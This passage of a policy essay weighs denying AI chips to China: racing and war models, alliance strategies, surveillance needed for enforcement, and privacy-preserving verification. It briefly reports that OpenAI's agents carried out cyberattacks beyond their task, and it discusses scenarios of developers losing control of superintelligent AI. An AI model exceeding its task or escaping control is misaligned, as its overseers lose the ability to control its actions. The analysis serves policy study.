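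Plan B also needs a willing government, and the evidence suggests that the United States doesn't have one. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead. If he is right, the United States already has a lead it could use to slow down, but Trump has chosen not to.

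Some advocates of a compute lead have a reason not to pause at all. Egan argues that the lead is likely to reinforce itself, because whoever has the most chips can run the most experiments and use its best models to design their successors. A government that accepts this will expect each month of delay to reduce its future advantage, rather than merely use up part of a lead it can spare.

### Fewer holders of dangerous AI

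Every additional government or company with a dangerous model adds to the risk of theft, accident or reckless use. Suppose each holder has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 6 percent for three holders and 18 percent for ten. The 2 percent is invented, but the combined chance would also rise with the number of holders if the figure were higher or lower.

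Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that whether someone can use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer builds and how it tests them. Each new developer is one more organisation that has to get this right, which strengthens the argument for denying compute. Hatz describes one scheme based on nuclear policy, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which member states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay outside.

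The gap between the holders may matter as well as their number. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues (2022) built a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors were especially dangerous. Compute denial could help by turning a near-tie into a clear lead. But using the extra time for safety work might not reduce the danger, because in the same model safety investments can raise the risk if they encourage developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

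The argument that fewer holders of advanced AI make the world safer supports non-proliferation better than it supports denying compute to China. Chinese companies already train models not far behind the American ones, so chip controls can slow China but can't remove it as a holder. The controls might even add holders later, because a complete Chinese supply chain could equip states that Washington would have refused. Egan reports that China is putting close to $100 billion into making its own chips through a state investment fund and is already promising local data centres to developing countries. The argument also depends on each holder's risk staying fixed, but a state that feels cornered may take more chances.

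Amodei distinguishes between destruction, which a small group can cause if defence is much harder than attack, and seizing power, which requires enough strength to overcome everyone else. Keeping AI from many small actors reduces the danger of destruction. It does little to prevent a seizure of power, and can make one more likely by leaving the strongest holder with fewer rivals of similar strength.

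### An alliance of democracies

Amodei's answer to that problem, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is that a group of democracies should be the strongest holder of AI. The coalition would withhold chips from its adversaries while "scaling quickly" itself to gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one, which it would turn into military superiority. As more countries joined to share AI's benefits, the isolated adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracies had the upper hand. Max Tegmark quotes the proposal's central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it.

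In his 2026 essay, Amodei argues that it matters a great deal who builds powerful AI first. Today's dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI could do much of their work. It could also read a whole population's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, the first country to reach this point might become very hard to catch. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, since China is second in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

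Amodei therefore opposes selling China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and calls this perhaps the most important single measure available. Some favour sales because they would keep China dependent on American technology. Amodei replies that China will build its own chip industry anyway, and that selling it chips meanwhile only speeds up its AI. He published this in the same month that the Trump administration allowed licensed sales of the H200. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he also asked Washington to act against smuggling and against remote access to data centres abroad. The November rule restricted remote access. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so stands to gain from the controls he wants, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but doesn't refute them.

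The least believable part of the plan is its ending, in which China accepts the coalition's terms. Beijing's response so far has been hostile. Hatz cites the Baruch Plan, a precedent that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) draw on. Under that plan, the United States proposed after 1945 to place nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In Boudreaux's account, the later treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The coalition would instead seek agreement while one side was clearly superior.

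Amodei's own estimate of how long denial can work creates another difficulty. A delay of a few years may decide who gets powerful AI first, but it can't keep China from getting it eventually. If being first brings no lasting advantage, denial only postpones the AI-equipped dictatorship he fears. A lasting advantage would make denial much more valuable, but the world would then depend heavily on how the winning democracies behaved.

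### If nobody can control what is built

Tegmark, an AI safety researcher at MIT, thinks the alliance would be running a "suicide race" to AGI. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he argues that both sides lose this one if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it. In his view, researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and most alignment work has trained models to avoid saying bad things rather than to avoid having bad goals. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a workable plan for control.

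Amodei and Tegmark disagree about how likely developers are to lose control of AI. Amodei accepts that AI systems are unpredictable and that losing control of them is a real danger, but he thinks the arguments that this is inevitable, or even probable, rest on hidden assumptions. The disagreement matters a great deal for the alliance. If whoever builds AGI has a 90 percent chance of losing control of it, then who builds it matters in only one case out of ten, whereas at 10 percent it matters in nine. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents count somewhat in Tegmark's favour, since a leading developer failed to keep its agents to their task. But we can't infer from them how a far more capable system would behave, or how much better safeguards could become.

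Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific purposes. Each country would set binding safety standards out of self-interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and would forbid AGI until developers could show in numbers that it was safe. His model is jet engines, whose makers must demonstrate a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they could press other countries to adopt them.

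Tegmark's attack applies more to "scaling quickly" than to withholding chips, which a country can do without racing. Amodei partly separated the two in September, when he kept his demand for chip controls but argued for slower progress at home. Tegmark could still object that China would see the controls as a sign that a race was under way. He expects that if the West pursues the alliance strategy, China will respond in kind and both sides will cut corners on safety.

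### Whether the denying side stays democratic

Amodei ranks democratic governments just below the Chinese Communist Party among the actors he worries could misuse powerful AI. AI tools need so few people to run them, he argues, that a government could use them to get around the usual safeguards, which some democracies are already losing. He thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

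Amodei would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to rule on because democracies may need them for defence. His main fear about them is that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes requiring such weapons to respond to court orders and legislation.

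An essay in Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". Its author objects that Amodei would hand this power to an American military commanded by a president the author considers imperialist. Marsh raises a related concern within the argument for a lead. Under Plan B, leaders could more easily claim that strategy required them to keep the best models to themselves, and that openness would slow the country down.

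The limits Amodei proposes would address much of this if governments adopted them, but compute denial doesn't require them to. A government can enforce chip controls on China while rejecting every restriction on its own use of AI. The controls also take effect as soon as a department issues a rule, whereas some of the protections he wants would need new legislation or perhaps a constitutional amendment. The alliance could therefore have its advantage over other countries for at least some years without the limits meant to make that advantage safe.

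## Could denial cause reckless racing or war?

A lead gives the leader time for safety work only if its rival accepts being behind. The rival might instead skip precautions to catch up, or use force to stop the leader. Scholars modelled both reactions well before the United States restricted chips, and their models help show when compute denial would make things worse.

### A race in which safety costs speed

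*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

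The danger depends partly on the number of teams and on their enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The danger also depends on how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. The smaller µ is, the closer the teams usually are, and the more likely it is that cutting corners will decide the race.

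Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium under three states of knowledge. At this equilibrium, no team would gain if it alone changed its safety level. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1, which means a team can gain as much by dropping all precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
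|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages are not estimates of real danger, and they fall quickly when capability counts for more. With µ = 4, for example, the risk for two teams at full enmity that know each other's capabilities is 23 percent instead of 67 percent. The direction of the effects is more informative. Enmity makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

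The surprising result is that racing is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are, because knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to cut corners.

### What denial changes in the model

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety follows a simple rule. Call its margin over the second team Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it accepts second place, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

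s = Δ ÷ e

(or complete safety, if Δ is larger than e) before the second team finds it worthwhile to challenge.

Advocates of compute denial want to increase the leader's margin, Δ, but critics fear that denial increases enmity, e. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If denial raises the margin to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to 20 percent. If enmity also rises, to 0.8, the risk goes up to 50 percent. In this version of the model, denial reduces the danger only if it increases the margin by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

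Nobody has measured enmity in this sense. China threatened countermeasures over the November rule, but Xi still met Trump on the day it took effect.

The gap that matters is between the two leading teams, wherever they are. If both are American companies, keeping chips from China doesn't widen it. Denial doesn't reduce the number of teams much either, since China already has several.

Denial probably also reduces what rivals know about each other's compute, since a country under export controls has reasons to hide its chips. In the table, this means moving from the right-hand column to the middle one, which makes no difference at full enmity and raises the risk at lower enmity. But with µ = 4 and full enmity, the same secrecy would cut the risk for two teams from 23 to 8 percent. In the model, then, hidden compute can make a race more or less reckless, depending on µ and the level of enmity.

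It also leaves out a losing state's options to steal a rival's model, sabotage its data centres or start a war.

### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

War is destructive, so two states could usually both do better by agreeing to divide what they dispute roughly as a war would. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they may fail to agree even when each knows the other's strength. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong. Its declining rival may then prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Powell finds that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

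A simplified version shows how large the shift has to be. Let p0 be the declining state's chance of winning a war now and p1 its chance later. Let c be the cost of war to each side, as a share of what is at stake, and d the weight the states give to the future, between 0 and 1. Fighting now is worth p0 − c. If the declining state waits, the most it can get today is everything at stake, which counts for 1 − d. Later, the rising state will not accept less than it could get by fighting, which is 1 − p1 − c. It can therefore credibly leave its rival at most p1 + c. War is unavoidable if

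p0 − c > (1 − d) + d(p1 + c).

This version assumes that the rising state later gives up everything it can credibly give up. It might instead take all the savings from avoiding war and leave its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, p1 − c. The declining state then fights if

p0 − c > (1 − d) + d(p1 − c).

The next table uses invented numbers: p0 = 0.5, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9. Fighting now is worth 0.40.

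| Later chance of winning (p1) | Value of waiting if the rising state is generous | Value of waiting if it takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60: peace | 0.42: peace |
| 0.40 | 0.55: peace | 0.37: war |
| 0.30 | 0.46: peace | 0.28: war |
| 0.20 | 0.37: war | 0.19: war |

The declining state fights once its later chance of winning drops below about 23 percent if it expects a generous rival, or below about 43 percent if it expects a grasping one. The states' strength is the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from how the declining state expects its rival to behave once ahead. Announcing Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand, is therefore risky, because it suggests to Beijing that the winner would not be generous.

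Under the model, the danger of denying chips depends on whether denial speeds up a shift in power or slows one down. If China were about to overtake the United States, withholding chips could steady the balance of power and give Washington an alternative to force. If the United States is already pulling away, the same policy speeds up China's relative decline. The November rule would probably extend the American lead by five or six weeks at most, which seems too little to cause a large, rapid shift in either country's chances in a war. It could cause such a shift if AI were improving so fast that a few weeks decided which country dominated.

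Nuclear weapons also make fighting much more destructive. If the damage to each side rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the generous version of the model never produces war, even when the declining state expects to have no chance of winning later.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that theories of this kind don't explain how fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one side completely, which is rare. This matters for AI because an attack on data centres would delay a rival's programme without ending it. Once the rival rebuilt, the attacker would face the same problem again, and the rival would have more reason to take revenge.

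### Japan in 1941

The usual historical warning is the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, froze Japan's assets and in practice stopped selling it oil. That December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it then seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

How far the embargo caused the war is open to dispute. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and Washington cut off the oil in response to its expansion. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, also count Japan among the weak but rising states that went to war. This fits poorly with Powell's model, in which a rising state should keep the peace and let its power grow. Monteiro and Debs fault earlier theories for leaving out how a state's growth depends on the international economy.

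That criticism suggests one way to fit Japan into the model. A country that relies on imports rises only as long as others sell to it, so an embargo can turn a rising state into a declining one. Each month without imports left Japan with less oil, and waiting would have worsened its chances in a war.

Chip controls put much less time pressure on China than the oil cut-off put on Japan. Chips keep working for years, whereas oil is gone once an army burns it. China also makes some AI chips and can still rent others abroad. Japan could hope to pump oil from captured wells, but a captured chip factory would soon need machines, parts and expertise from the countries that had just been attacked. The Japanese case is therefore better evidence about a sudden, nearly complete cut-off than about the partial controls now in force.

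### Taiwan

TSMC's factories make Taiwan the place where a contest over chips could most easily become a war. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait escalates. But the dispute over the island's status is much older than AI, and Beijing would have many other reasons to attack or to hold back.

Compute denial could remove one of China's reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. If Chinese companies can't buy TSMC's best chips, China loses less when a war stops TSMC's factories, while the United States loses as much as before. This effect is limited for now, because Chinese companies still rent TSMC-made chips abroad and buy many ordinary chips from Taiwan.

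If the factories stopped today, neither side would get many new advanced chips, and the United States would keep its larger stock. China would gain an advantage only if its own factories could keep adding chips while American supply stood still. Export controls encourage China to build that capacity, so its incentive to stop the factories may grow even as the controls become less effective. A stronger incentive would not show that Beijing intends to act on it.

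### When the prize is superintelligence

People who think superintelligence could give its owner lasting military dominance are the most worried about preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the theory of commitment problems to this case and finds a significant risk of an attack before any state develops superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence is also a case against it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. To be decisive against a nuclear power, the advantage would have to undermine its ability to retaliate, so China or Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They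 might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and gamble that the war would stay limited.

The paper considers three ways in which a racing state might escape this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The state might keep its progress secret, but that is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Or its rivals might believe they could win themselves, but that requires a close race with no time left for safety.

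If rivals can steal the leader's models through espionage, the lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them also takes away a peaceful way of catching up, and they may turn to force.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, because otherwise other states would keep pace. Such fast improvement would also leave developers the least time to work out how to control the AI. If they did control it, the few people in charge would gain power over their own country as well as others.

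These dangers suggest three ways an unchecked race could end. The trailing state could attack once it sees that waiting will weaken its position, the leader could lose control of its AI, or the leader could keep control and be able to dominate everyone else, including its allies. If AI takes over most AI research, the leader's advantage may keep growing, giving a trailing state less reason to wait for a second chance.

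Katzke and Futerman describe a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, so they don't conclude that a race is inevitable. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold is low because a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to one in two. If it were worth more than 10, each side would race whatever it expected of the other, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

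The paper's optimism depends on governments believing that even a victory would be dangerous. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he doesn't believe this. Each new chip restriction could also weaken trust between the two sides.

However, the paper does not rule out chip controls. It distinguishes a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying ahead in technology generally, and a government could pursue that aim without joining such a race.

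### Would governments really attack over AI?

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect key systems from networks, and an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, superintelligence would not give the advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume, as the racers do, and the reasons to race and to attack would both be much weaker.

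Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail. Rendall and colleagues say this may not happen soon, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they think leaders might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

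War could also start without any plan to stop a rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may overestimate its chances. A hidden cyberattack could leave a government confident in weapons that no longer worked. A weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions to AI because it feared being unable to respond in time.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that a mutual threat of sabotage will turn fear of attack into a source of stability. They want to keep officials from accepting a high risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse, an attitude they compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

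Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if each side can see the other's project in time and disable it without starting a larger war. Critics doubt that these conditions hold. Rendall and colleagues cite replies including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Cyberattacks may not stop a well-protected project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could lead to the war that the threat is supposed to prevent. Mueller adds that a state may be unable to prove who carried out a covert attack, which makes such attacks harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

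Compute denial is hard to combine with this kind of deterrence. Sabotage is a more believable threat when a rival's chips sit in a few large, known data centres. A country that smuggles chips or spreads them over hidden sites is harder to watch and stop.

### Does a rival without hope stop racing?

Defenders of denial have a good reply to the racing models. A country with little chance of winning has less reason to take risks, so a wide lead could slow the race. This agrees with Armstrong's model, in which a larger lead lets the leader act more safely.

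Denial might also make the side that imposes it less inclined to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. If chip controls cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent, waiting would be safer, but the controls would help only if the government used them as a reason to wait.

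But hope of winning might also help keep a rival from attacking. A country that loses this hope may give up the race and accept second place, or it may decide that it has to stop the leader by other means. Its choice depends on how bad it expects second place to be. Denial is therefore safer when the leader also gives a believable assurance that it will not use its advantage to threaten the rival government's survival. Powell's argument explains why such an assurance is hard to give, and agreed limits on both sides are one attempt to provide it.

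### Whether Beijing is racing at all

All this assumes that the rival cares about superintelligence, and China may not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when Washington sees regulation as helping China. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat.

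A claim can be true or false no matter who promotes it. China's public statements are limited evidence, because a government that was racing might keep quiet about it. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies compete hard to build better models, but the government may still mainly want AI for industry and the armed forces.

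If China is not racing to build superintelligence, the controls might start a race by persuading Chinese leaders that superintelligence will decide who dominates. The danger of a preventive attack would be low at first, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has little reason to fear a rival building it, but the danger would rise if American policy convinced Chinese leaders otherwise.

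### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of the RAND volume that the most dangerous time is the long, unclear period before AGI arrives. States that can't tell what their rivals have built tend to assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in early Cold War crises. Faster development could shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an adversary might interpret their next move.

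Kreps's defense of racing assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of training runs and similar signs. She suggests tracking compute and electricity use to make this easier, but concedes that a state which opens up while its rival stays closed may put itself at a disadvantage. Compute denial works against her proposal because it gives the denied country a reason to hide what she wants others to see.

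Knowing a rival's progress can prevent panic if AGI brings only a gradual advantage, but if the advantage is decisive, the losing side can use that knowledge to judge when it must act.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees with Kreps about speed. He notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relax theirs. Companies once held some models back for months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model. Better testing methods may explain some of that change, but Brundage attributes part of it to competition.

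Kreps and Brundage also expect very different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would make the unclear period long and worth shortening. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the unclear period will be short anyway, and going faster would mostly leave less time for testing.

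## Does enforcing compute denial require a surveillance state?

A government that denies chips to a rival has to find out who makes them, who buys them and where they end up. How much more it needs to know depends on what it wants to prevent. It needs information about chipmakers, cloud companies and their biggest customers to stop Chinese companies from assembling large clusters. Stopping everyone in the world from ever building a particular kind of dangerous model might eventually require information about anyone who owns a good computer.

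### From chip factories to chat logs

The table lists six measures, starting with the least intrusive for ordinary users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for controlling compute by how close engineers are to making them work, and the last column uses those ratings.

| Measure | Who comes under watch | What the authorities learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
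| Registering factories and chips | Chipmakers | How many AI chips exist and who received them | Near-term |
| Checking buyers | Chip buyers and large cloud customers | Names, owners, stated purpose | Near-term |
| Inspecting data centres | Data-centre operators | Number of chips, power use, security | Usable now |
| Chips that report their location | Whoever holds the chip | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
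| Classifying workloads | Cloud customers | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if customers cooperate; near-term if they try to evade it |
| Reading what users do | Everyone who uses an AI service | Questions, documents, plans | Not rated |

Registration affects very few firms. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. A government would learn almost nothing about any private person from a register of these chips.

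Checks on compute buyers work like the identity checks banks make. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended them for American cloud companies. Providers would verify the identity and ownership of large customers and count the chip-hours they use, without inspecting their data or code. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for such checks on foreigners renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations. That much compute cost at least $100 million, so the checks would not have affected private individuals. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

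A customer can evade these checks by splitting a job between several providers, each of which sees only a harmless part. To catch this, the providers or the government would have to pool customer records. Each time the government lowered the threshold, the pooled records would include smaller customers.

Inspectors can already visit data centres and count chips, but visits take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It goes much further, providing for continuous checks that may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and heat. The treaty's agency could also rerun an operator's declared workloads at its own site to check the declaration. If the workload consisted of answering customers' questions, the agency would need those questions to rerun it.

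A trusted server can check a chip's location without GPS by sending it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has therefore made a round trip of at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area. A cheat can delay a reply but can't speed it up, although someone who copied the chip's secret key could answer from another place. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. This method would reveal the rough position of a company's machine, but nothing about the people using it.

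Cloud companies can also guess what a job is without inspecting its contents, because AI training has a characteristic pattern of power use, network traffic and processor activity. In research that Ansari describes, software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their jobs.

Even 95 percent accuracy would leave many flagged jobs to check. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are secret training runs, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It will flag nine or ten of the secret runs along with about 500 innocent jobs. Someone then has to look more closely at all of them to find the secret runs.

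### When a rule is about uses

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a paper from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes a more thorough method. Devices would tap the network cables in a data centre and record what goes in and out of the chips. Inspectors would use computers with no outside connection to examine random samples of the records. They could then tell whether the chips were training a model or only running one, whether that model was on an approved list, and whether anyone was using it for a forbidden purpose.

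A checker doesn't need to understand what users wrote to tell training a model from running one, or one model from another. But a person or a program has to read that text to find a forbidden purpose, at which point monitoring companies also means monitoring people.

American export controls have already taken a small step in this direction. The November 2026 rule makes an exception for recommender systems, and enforcing it requires someone to check that a Chinese video platform is using its rented chips to rank videos and not to generate text. That takes some knowledge of the platform's workloads, but not of what any particular viewer watches.

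A rule can also reach individuals through the hardware it covers. CNAS (2024), the think tank that published Egan's report, points out that since October 2023 American companies have needed permission to export certain consumer graphics processors, which people may buy to play video games. So far the requirement applies to exports, and no American has to register a home computer.

### Uranium or Xanax

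The forum author dsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, thinks severe control of the world's compute would probably create greater risks than it removed. dsj argues that AI chips are general-purpose, so controlling them closely would intrude on the privacy of all the people and industries that depend on them. Defenders of such control often compare the chips to uranium, but uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can monitor it without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity.

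Dsj spent months looking for a way to identify or block only the excessively risky uses of chips while preserving privacy for nearly all the others, and concluded that there was probably none. Dsj argues that whoever enforced strict compute denial would therefore hold great power, and that at a time when democracies are weakening, rulers might use it to keep power permanently. Dsj thinks the result could be worse than human extinction. Dsj still considers some export controls and customer checks justifiable.

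Sastry and colleagues, who find the uranium comparison encouraging, accept part of this criticism. They write that enriched uranium has fewer possible uses than a capable model, and that chips are harder to detect at borders because they aren't radioactive. A government can monitor the supply of chips more easily than the supply of nuclear equipment, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the main international list of nuclear supplies has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But it will find it much harder to separate dangerous uses of chips from acceptable ones.

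Scott Alexander argued the opposite in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He defended the chip rules in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China. The rules would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts about their work and prove that they run the code they claim to run. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

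Alexander compares regulating chips to regulating addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, keep their stock secure and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and the country has not become a police state. He expects chips to be easier to regulate because the firms are fewer and larger. He roughly guesses that the chip industry's regulations would go from about average among American industries to the 95th percentile in how annoying they are. He adds that some of the rules already exist, such as the customer checks of January 2026.

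The comparison with medicines supports Alexander's argument less than he suggests. By his own account, the system keeps records on individuals, since pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. People tolerate this partly because a prescription reveals only one fact about a patient, whereas an equivalent record of AI use could reveal a person's business plans, illnesses and politics. The January precedent he cites is also narrow, because those checks were conditions for selling certain chips to China, not rules for every buyer in the world.

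His best evidence is a case of surveillance unrelated to chip controls. In February 2026, a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the gunman's ChatGPT account months earlier because of violent posts. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided against it. AI companies can already read what their users write, and a government could order them to report more of it without controlling any chips. This shows that surveillance doesn't require compute denial, but more monitoring equipment could still be harmful.

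Alexander mentions that Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning companies would keep no record of what people ask. A critical review of the plan, *AI 2040*, finds its privacy guarantees weak. The plan would tap data-centre networks to check how chips are used, and the review objects that these taps would let governments read most AI use as plain text. According to the review, the plan caps services with full zero data retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, allows up to 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and allows up to 100 billion with no such protection. If the world used all three allowances in full, full privacy would apply to about a millionth of the total computing power.

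One of its authors replied that the plan would still work with a far larger private share. They argued that the alternatives would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how governments and companies used it. But the author accepted that governments might adopt the plan and later drop its privacy protections.

The two sides disagree less than their language implies. Alexander mostly defends registration and inspection of large firms, and dsj accepts milder measures of that kind. They disagree about whether controls can stay limited to such measures. That depends on whether hardware can prove compliance without exposing users, and on whether building dangerous AI will continue to require a large firm.

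### Proof without disclosure

In principle, a data centre could prove that it obeyed a rule and reveal nothing else. Sastry and colleagues imagine a regulator receiving only a yes or no. Arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem, using "information barriers" that show enough about a nuclear warhead to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement, without revealing the warhead's design.

One way to do this for AI is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It can sign a statement about which program ran inside. Microsoft already sells a service that runs language models this way, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Ansari reports that the version on the H100 does not yet work across several chips, and frontier training needs thousands. Researchers have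 also repeatedly broken into Intel's older sealed environments, and a government with physical possession of the chips would have more time and money than they did.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without giving away the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three things that existing systems can certify:

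- that a particular model produced a particular output
- that a developer carried out each training step on the declared data
- that a training run had some stated property, such as the addition of noise to protect the privacy of people in the data

Cryptographic proofs are still far too expensive for the largest models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that their cost is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable and that none of the four vendors it studied sells them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds, but offers a weaker guarantee. A customer can detect when a provider has substituted a model that behaves substantially differently, but could miss a subtle change.

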